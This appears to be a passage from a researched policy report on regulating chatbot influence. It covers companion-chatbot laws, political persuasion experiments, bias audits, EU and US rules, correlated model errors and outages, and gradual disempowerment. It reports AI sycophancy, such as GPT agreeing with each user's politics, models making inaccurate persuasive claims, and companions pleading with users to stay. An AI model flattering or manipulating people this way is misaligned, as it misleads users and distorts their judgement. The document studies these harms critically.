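How much the Chinese rules achieve may depend on enforcement. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a large technology company, although the authorities can also order a service to stop. The rules already seem to have changed what companies offer. Maynard reports in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent's Yuanbao app removed its companion chatbots two weeks before the rules took effect, and that ByteDance and Alibaba scheduled removals from their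 main apps for the day they did. For a company with many other products, dropping the feature may be easier than proving that it doesn't make anyone dependent, but the removals took away companions that some users had valued.

The reminders probably do less. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year already knows it is a machine, and a person who chats for 110 minutes six times a day would never see China's two-hour notice.

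All these laws also have trouble with general-purpose chatbots. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* observes that Oregon and Washington struggle to define a companion chatbot clearly. Yet people become attached to ordinary assistants too. Sharma and colleagues found severe emotional attachment in one Claude conversation in 1,200 and severe dependency in one in 2,500. A provider might argue that the sycophantic GPT-4o was a question-answering tool, so China's measures did not cover it. Rules based on what a chatbot does in a conversation would avoid this gap, just as duties based on the subject of a question would help someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

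China's rules also make monitoring harder, because providers may not pass chat data to third parties without the user's consent or a legal basis. This protects people from data brokers, but it would also prevent researchers from getting the data unless another law gave them access.

### Cognitive integrity as a legal standard

Companion laws cover one kind of product and mostly one age group. *Why we turn to AI systems*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a broader standard called *cognitive integrity*. People have cognitive integrity when they can direct their own attention, decisions, critical thinking and emotions, and can act on their own goals without an outside system steering them. Nobody develops without influence, so the standard allows it if a person could become aware of it, judge it against their own goals and contest it, and if the system doesn't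 exploit what it knows about their weaknesses to get around their judgement.

Undisclosed paid steering fails this test because users cannot contest influence they have no way of noticing. A chatbot that argues openly for a cheaper pension passes. The standard would also change what a regulator has to prove. Showing that a chatbot caused someone's depression is very hard, because depression usually has many causes. Under the proposal, the regulator would only need to show that a particular feature works in a way known to create a risk, so it could act before anyone had a diagnosis.

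The Centre for Future Generations bases the idea on rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, especially mental integrity and freedom of thought. It acknowledges that the Charter provides no working standard for this purpose, does not bind companies directly and is untested against influence that builds up gradually.

A critic could fairly call the idea too vague to enforce. Advertisers, priests and good teachers all try to change what people want, and often know more about those people than they would like. A company could not test its chatbot for "cognitive integrity" before release, and two judges might disagree about the same conversation. China's narrower measures already face a similar complaint. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), by two legal scholars, argues that the measures' concepts need better definitions. Vague rules are also easy to abuse. The article that forbids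 Chinese companions to foster dependence also forbids content that goes against "socialist core values", and a government that decides what counts as unhealthy influence can favour its own influence.

Cognitive integrity would therefore work better as a reason for specific rules than as a rule itself. Lawmakers could ban chatbots from steering users for undisclosed payment, require tests for sycophancy, and stop companion apps from begging users not to leave. A company can check whether it complies with each of these rules. Courts could use the broader principle to settle doubtful cases.

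Another objection is that laws on companion chatbots are paternalistic. If a lonely widower enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening, it isn't obvious that the state should discourage him, particularly if he would otherwise be watching television. The IAPP remarks that in many ways companion laws "seek to regulate loneliness". The objection is strong for adults but weak for children. It is also weaker against rules on what companies do than against limits on what users may choose, since a rule that bans a chatbot from pleading with the widower when he says goodnight doesn't take away anything he wanted.

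A provider could let users judge its influence on them by asking a sample, a month after they had taken the chatbot's advice on something important, whether they were glad they had. OpenAI said after the April update that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and a published survey would show whether it had. Claude users who regretted their messages gave lower ratings, which suggests that people can recognise this kind of harm afterwards. But users who held false beliefs stayed satisfied, so someone else has to compare those beliefs with the facts. This is fairly easy when the belief concerns vaccine safety and much harder when it is political.

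## Political opinions: who may judge a chatbot's influence

People sometimes change their minds after talking to chatbots about questions that evidence alone cannot settle, such as whether the rich should pay more tax or whether abortion should be legal. Anyone who oversees chatbots needs a standard for distinguishing welcome changes, where the chatbot informed people, from worrying ones, where it manipulated them, and the choice of standard is itself political.

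### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults in total. Each participant in the main groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the model to argue for one of 707 positions on a politically balanced list. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

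Participants moved about 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. This is a change in average agreement, such as from 50 to 59.4, and doesn't mean 9% of people switched sides. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or three to four points.

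The experiments compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts for each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
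| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to voters mattered least in these experiments, so a rule against using voters' personal data would leave most of a chatbot's persuasive power intact. Much of the fear about digital campaigning concerns such tailoring, especially since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for targeting voters.

The second row of the table matters because the method takes few resources. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the method raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. So a campaign or a foreign government would not need a leading AI company's help.

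The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up led it to make more inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

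With every method combined, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a conversation contained 22.5 claims on average, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

These participants were paid to take part, whereas real voters can close the app. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study of the 2024 US presidential race that found a smaller effect. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The models in both studies are now old, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can be more persuasive than professional or highly skilled human persuaders.

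### Chatbots that nobody has told to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied the influence of such chatbots and proposed a way to judge whether it is good.

Their standard is the *deliberative poll*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers ask for their views again. The change suggests what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issues properly.

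Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel, to show how much views would shift without such a discussion.

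The main result favours the models, because the AI conversations tended to shift support for proposals in the same direction as the citizens' discussions had. The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

In the other, less favourable result, the AI conversations left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican about the same, whereas the citizens' discussions had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Participants' opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out after they talked to AI, though the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a chatbot is more likely than a stranger from the other party to agree with you, but they did not test this.

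There are also reasons to be cautious about the favourable result. Experts choose the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and language models learn from a lot of expert writing. If experts lean one way on an issue, both the materials and the models could move people in that direction, and this shared bias would count as a success in the comparison. Half of the 12 topics were about chatbots, and the study left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll, so it covers few of the questions on which people most distrust one another's sources.

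### Three standards that can disagree

Regulators could judge a chatbot's political influence by at least three standards. *Political balance* requires the chatbot to treat the two sides alike. *Accuracy* requires its claims to be true. *Resemblance to fair deliberation* requires it to change people's opinions roughly as a well-run discussion among citizens would.

One of the 65 proposals was for the government to give every adult $1,000 a month. With about 270 million American adults, this would cost over $3 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits. Suppose citizens who deliberate on the proposal become 10 points less favourable to it, mainly because they learn the cost. The table shows three hypothetical chatbots that discuss the proposal with similar people.

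| What the chatbot does | Fall in support | Balance | Accuracy | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each side equal space, and repeats a claim that the grants would cost $300 billion | None | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Gives eight true arguments against and none in favour | 25 points | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Gives both sides' best true arguments, including the real cost | 10 points | Disputed | Passes | Passes |

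The third chatbot seems the best, but whether it is balanced depends on the measure. A regulator who counts arguments would pass it, while one who expects a neutral chatbot to leave average opinion unchanged would fail it, because telling people the price shifts that average.

Accuracy is the easiest standard to defend, but it doesn't catch the selective use of true facts, which is how the second chatbot misleads people. The deliberation standard does, but the polls are expensive and go out of date. A chatbot might also inform people better than the citizens' discussion did, in which case a difference from the poll results would count in its favor. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating large differences individually, particularly any that would benefit the company.

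Given these weaknesses, the standards may be better used for different purposes. Accuracy can be a minimum requirement where facts can be checked. Deliberation is more useful as a warning sign that helps investigators decide where to look. Balance works best as a rule about how chatbots treat users, so that a socialist and a conservative who ask for the same kind of help get the same effort, whatever they end up believing.

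### What counts as manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies to a system with these effects even if the provider did not intend them.

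Suppose a party runs a chatbot that makes seven inaccurate claims per conversation and moves undecided voters by 16 points. A court might call the chatbot deceptive, although the party could reply that it had asked the chatbot only for facts and evidence. It would be hard to show that any particular voter would have chosen differently without the chatbot. The ban's requirement of significant harm would be even harder to meet, because the court would have to explain why voting for that party harms people. The ban fits election fraud much better, such as using a chatbot to tell one party's supporters the wrong polling day.

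The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant to prevent harm. It covers the most powerful models and lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that providers must assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its concern here is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act obliges all providers of these models to assess and reduce such risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so.

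Each company that signs the code decides how much manipulation risk is acceptable and justifies the decision to the Commission's AI Office. The code therefore requires companies to measure persuasion but sets no standard for it. It also misses small models. The Act presumes that a model poses these large-scale risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training the small model that matched GPT-4o in the persuasion experiments took less than a tenth of that.

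### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, applies more directly to elections. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first generative AI service under the law's strictest rules, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will then have to assess and reduce risks including harm to elections and fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

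The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. But a user can also discuss politics with ChatGPT without it searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when they discuss whom to vote for. In the experiments, conversations of the second kind changed people's opinions.

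The Commission might have designated ChatGPT as a platform instead, as it does with social media. Stan points out that platform law protects companies from liability for content their users upload, so that label could have implied that a chatbot's answers are somebody else's words.

OpenAI may not be able to keep the chat function entirely out of its DSA risk assessment. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the assessment must include "related systems" and argue that the chat function could be one. This is the better reading, since chat and search share one text box and a user may not notice when a search begins. The Commission or a court will have to settle the question.

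The DSA lets outsiders look for unacceptable political influence, though it doesn't define what is acceptable either. OpenAI will have to pay for independent audits and keep a public archive of the advertisements it carries. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study risks to elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT gives different answers to users with different political views.

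### The US rules on "woke AI"

The US government has its own standard, but only for the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies how to apply it. Language models must be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

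In practice, the rules mostly require paperwork. Every vendor must supply its usage policy, a summary of how it built and tested the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model.

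Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. In May, the energy department issued a letter on the principles to guide its contracts (DOE, 2026). The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable.

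Some of these disclosures would help the public too. A citizen who uses ChatGPT at home has as much reason as a federal agency to know how it scored on a bias test. Vought's guidance doesn't require agencies to publish what they receive, but a future version could require this without telling any company what its chatbot should say.

### What the 2026 audits found

Companies already test their own models for political bias. OpenAI uses about 500 questions in five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and has a model grade the answers. In October 2025 it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of bias. Anthropic uses pairs of opposing requests, such as an essay for a policy and another against it, and checks whether both get the same quality of help. In November 2025 it scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet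 4.5 at 94% and GPT-5 at 89%. Anthropic published its method, and its results are somewhat more credible because they rank a rival first.

Both tests use single questions and vary the wording, not the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) varied the user instead. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, each imaginary user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked the same question as everyone else, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

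On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT took a position and agreed with whatever side the user was on.
- Gemma, an open model from Google, refused to take a position with anyone.
- Claude gave its view to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else, though it didn't adjust that view to please them.
- Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

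On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held firm with every user. Grok gave the most ground to climate sceptics.

GPT tells both liberals and conservatives that their existing views are right, so its answers cancel out in an average and make it look perfectly balanced. This agreement may be one reason AI conversations fail to narrow the gap between the parties. A test of even-handedness should therefore report results separately for each kind of user. It should also count refusals, since a chatbot that talks to only one side isn't neutral. Timoneda found that Grok's behaviour changed between versions, which is another reason to test every major update.

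Another audit tested how chatbots' memories of their users affect the sources they cite on the US midterm elections of November 2026. These memories are short notes that many chatbots store and draw on in later conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models the same questions and search results in 3,000 trials and changed only the memory. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Notes that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations politically to the right. The note about distrust also raised citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points.

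A user who asks for a favourite newspaper should probably get it. A stored memory is different, because the user may have complained about the media once, months earlier, and not know that the remark now affects which sources they see about a candidate. A chatbot could tell the user when a memory has influenced its choice of political sources, and offer to answer without it. Hagar ran the models in open software built for research, so the audit shows how they respond to such memories, not what voters saw in ChatGPT or Claude.

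When judging a chatbot's influence, language can matter as much as politics. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages before the 2024 European and US elections. They found major inconsistencies in whether the chatbots blocked election questions. An English-language audit could therefore mislead a Greek or Polish regulator.

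Outsiders can run many of these tests without a company's permission, but a short script can't imitate a user whose history builds up over weeks. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had 1,120 AI agents pose as users of the social network X for 24 days, each with a fixed personality and politics. X's recommended feed gave more prominence to right-leaning content than its chronological feed did. Researchers could have similar agents chat with an assistant every day before an election and compare the answers.

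### The free-speech objection

Many people would object to any government office that judges a chatbot's political answers. A newspaper may support a party, and readers who dislike that can buy another paper. On this view, a company should be equally free to offer a conservative or socialist chatbot, and adults free to use it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. That case was about social media feeds, and courts have not settled how far the same protection covers machine-generated text.

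Governments have also given people reason to worry. Trump's order demands neutrality, but its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which his opponents tend to support. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded records from four technology companies after several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the rankings might be consumer fraud. A company that depends on government contracts or permits may change its chatbot's answers even if no official formally orders it to. Because it's cheaper to train one model for everyone, the terms that the US government sets for its own purchases could also affect the answers ordinary users get.

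One reply is that leaving chatbots alone lets a few companies steer opinion, and these companies can change a model's political behaviour overnight without telling anyone. A newspaper's readers can all see the same front page and argue about it, while each chatbot user gets a private answer. The comparison with newspapers is therefore a better argument for making chatbots' behaviour visible than for leaving them alone.

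This reply justifies disclosure, but not letting officials decide which opinions are acceptable. A law could require large providers to publish test results for users with different political views, and to reveal any instruction or payment that favours a party or policy. An openly socialist chatbot would be legal. The law could penalise content only for false statements about voting itself, such as dates, places and eligibility, which can be checked against official records.

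Someone still has to choose the tests, and a government could choose ones that flatter its side. It would be safer if several universities in different countries designed them, with funding that no minister could withdraw, and published every question after use. Randomly chosen citizens could decide which differences matter. One precedent is the 2023 Meta Community Forum, one of the polls behind *DeliberationBench*, in which Americans discussed how chatbots should handle perspectives and sources. Whoever organises the discussion still chooses its agenda, as Meta's involvement shows.

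Even disclosure requirements may be unconstitutional in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the requirement compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A requirement to publish political bias scores could be struck down for the same reason. American governments have more freedom as customers, so they could buy only from providers that publish their results, as long as they don't dictate what the results should be. In the EU, the DSA already requires large services to publish their risk assessments and audit reports, though companies may remove confidential information first.

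## Many institutions depending on the same few models

A chatbot's political slant matters more when more voters use it. Similarly, an error that would do little harm in one household or office can do a great deal of harm if it happens everywhere in the same week.

### When small errors happen together

Suppose a million customers of one bank ask a chatbot whether their savings are safe there. Each customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a false warning that the bank is about to fail. A customer who believes the warning moves £2,000 to another bank. The transfer takes a few minutes, and the customer can move the money back next week, so this is low-stakes reliance.

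If the errors are independent, about 1,000 customers a day get the false warning, give or take 32. The bank loses roughly £2 million in deposits and probably doesn't notice. But suppose everyone's chatbot runs on the same model, and a single fault produces the warning. Then nobody gets it on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the other day everybody does and £2 billion leaves the bank at once. The average is still 1,000 customers a day, but the worst case is now a bank run, which can hurt people who have never used a chatbot.

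Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. If *N* people each face an error with probability *p*, the typical spread around the average is

*√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))*

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone always errs together. In this example the spread is 32 customers when *ρ* is 0 and about 31,600 when it is 1. With a correlation of only 0.01 it is already about 3,160, a hundred times the independent figure.

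A law that sorts AI systems by use can easily miss this danger. The EU AI Act does not assign a higher risk to a question about personal savings when a million other people ask the same model that question on the same morning.

### Why a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even if no such disaster happens.

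In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

In an invented example, three people apply and only one is strong. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

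| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring the strong applicant, compared with 40.6% if both had kept their own recruiters. The shared list puts her last 20% of the time, and then neither firm hires her. With separate recruiters, the second firm assesses the remaining applicants independently, and both firms miss her less than 19% of the time.

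The loss in this example is small, and both firms gain from sharing the algorithm once it ranks the strong applicant first more than 62.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can also reduce the loss by anticipating how their rivals will use the same list.

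A more familiar worry is that if many institutions use one algorithm, it could reject a person everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without jobs whether or not firms share an algorithm. They add that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in ninety.

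That reply is weaker for loans, because banks can lend to everyone who passes. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If they all use the same score, 10% of reliable borrowers can't get a loan from any of them. If the banks' errors are independent, only one in 100,000 can't. But independent errors also make it easier for unreliable borrowers to get loans. If each bank wrongly accepts 10% of unreliable borrowers, about 41% of those borrowers can get a loan when the errors are independent, compared with 10% when the banks share a score.

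### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models protects people only if the models fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. Each question in the smaller collection had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would have picked the same one a third of the time by chance. Models agreed substantially more often than that, and two closely related models from Meta agreed in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

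Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, and so did more accurate models, whoever made them. The problem may therefore get worse as models improve. (Accurate models mostly miss the hardest questions, though, and some of those may have a faulty answer key.)

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because weaker models also voted and nobody knows beforehand which model will do best. But it shows that adding more models doesn't necessarily make an answer more reliable.

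There is weaker evidence that leading companies' models share confident mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on the same six questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample was too small to rule out chance.

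Shared errors make a second chatbot less useful for checking the first. If each is wrong on 2% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in 2,500. If the second is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, both will be wrong on one in 100. Asking both then still halves the risk of accepting an error, but that is much less protection than most people would expect when two answers agree.

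### The morning three chatbots failed

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at around the same time. Outages of a single service are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down together.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes failures at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for about half an hour from 7:43 a.m. Pacific time, and a second period of errors followed. Anthropic had problems with Claude's website, its coding tool and the API that other companies use to build Claude into their products. Grok's apps and its version on X also failed, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

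Users filed more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026). Most people who lose access to a chatbot don't report it, so the number of people affected was probably much higher.

Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, traced its outage to a computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause, but the apology shows that rival AI services can depend on the same building. A firm that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both that morning.

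The harm from outages like this has been modest so far. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* recorded 22 incidents in the year up to that morning, totaling 22 hours and 29 minutes of downtime. ChatGPT was therefore available about 99.7% of the time, and most people can put off a task like finishing an email for an hour.

People sometimes call AI *cognitive infrastructure*, because other activities depend on it for thinking much as they depend on the grid for electricity. The comparison works well for outages but less well for errors, because everyone notices a power cut, while a model that gives a million people the same wrong answer still appears to be working.

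### How finance oversees suppliers that everyone uses

Financial regulators already have rules for technology companies whose failure could disrupt many banks at once. In the UK, the Treasury can designate such a supplier as a *critical third party*. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (its arm for supervising banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee it together. They can set rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that when one provider serves thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

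The UK rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no companies until the Treasury designated four cloud providers in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). In November the Treasury added five more companies, listed in Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

Under the EU's equivalent, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), three European authorities choose the critical suppliers, partly from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. The authorities published their first list in November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The EU names in the table come from National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to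 financial sector* and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Number designated | 9 | 19 |
| Cloud and software | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and others |
| Financial data, payments and other services | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 | Bloomberg, London Stock Exchange Group, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and others |
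| OpenAI or Anthropic | No | Not on the November 2025 list |

Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, so a bank that uses a model this way already depends on a designated company. But UK oversight covers only particular services, as Wraight reports, and only their resilience (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). It would work much better for a cloud failure that cut banks off from a model than for a model that stayed online and misjudged borrowers at every bank.

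Regulators probably don't need a new law to designate an AI developer. UK law doesn't limit the number of designations, and DORA's definition of a technology supplier includes providers of software and data analytics (RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*). Regulators should designate a developer once enough banks depend on its model for work they can't quickly move elsewhere. The UK regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

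Designation would still leave the problem of shared mistakes, which the Mills Review also raised as a concern about personal finance.

### Backups, variety and drills

A backup supplier is the usual protection against outages. Form3, a payments company on the UK list, runs its services on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. A bank could do the same with AI models, but it would have to pay for spare capacity, test every important task on both models, and repeat the tests after each update. The backup provider would also need enough capacity for all the other customers switching to it at the same time. If a provider with 60% of the market goes down and its customers all switch to one with 30%, the second provider's traffic triples within minutes.

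Using a variety of models limits the damage from a shared fault but makes faults more frequent. Suppose the bank's million customers were spread evenly over ten models with independent faults. The chance that some customers get the false warning on a given day rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 100, but on a typical bad day customers move £200 million instead of £2 billion. A bank is much more likely to survive ten small runs than one large one. For a harm that just adds up, such as buying the wrong phone charger, ten small failures are no better than one big one, and everyone would do better to use the most accurate model.

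Hedden and Raghavan suggest that decision-makers could keep the benefits of variety by combining many algorithms into one, though they doubt whether this is practical. The results on Colombian law add to that doubt, since the majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best model. Disagreement between the models may be more useful than the vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so almost every time the majority was wrong, at least one model dissented. An office could send cases where the models disagree to a person. With 15 models this would flag far too many correct answers, but two or three well-chosen models might be enough.

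Regulators could look for shared mistakes with a *stress test*, which checks how institutions would cope with the same bad event. The Bank of England already does this for recessions. To test AI, the Bank could give every large lender the same 1,000 invented loan applications, including some from unusual applicants, such as people who have just returned from abroad. If every lender wrongly refused the same 60 people, the Bank would have found a fault that no lender could have seen from its own records. The lenders would need staff to run the applications and explain the results, but no real customers would be involved.

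Drills without AI show whether an office can keep working during an outage. A benefits office might have 200 staff who cost £40,000 a day and answer two and a half times as many letters with AI as without it. A full day's drill would leave 60% of the day's letters unanswered, and clearing them later would take about £24,000 of staff time. That would be a waste, since most outages last about an hour and letters can wait. A half-day drill for one team of ten would cost about £600 and reveal many of the same problems, such as a form that exists only inside the AI system. Full drills make sense for work that can't wait, such as sending out ambulances, and for skills that the earlier test shows are worth keeping.

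### If institutions stop needing people

Some researchers worry about what happens when institutions can work without people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that small advances in AI could slowly erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that this could end in catastrophe even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile AI.

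The argument's premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers. These people can strike, resign, refuse an order or take their money elsewhere. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may come to collect more revenue from a few AI companies than from millions of workers' wages. People would keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of the bargaining power that helps them defend those rights.

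The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to lobby for looser rules, and a government that relies on those companies for revenue would find it hard to refuse. Each step might look like an improvement, since an automated tax office could well be faster and more polite. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

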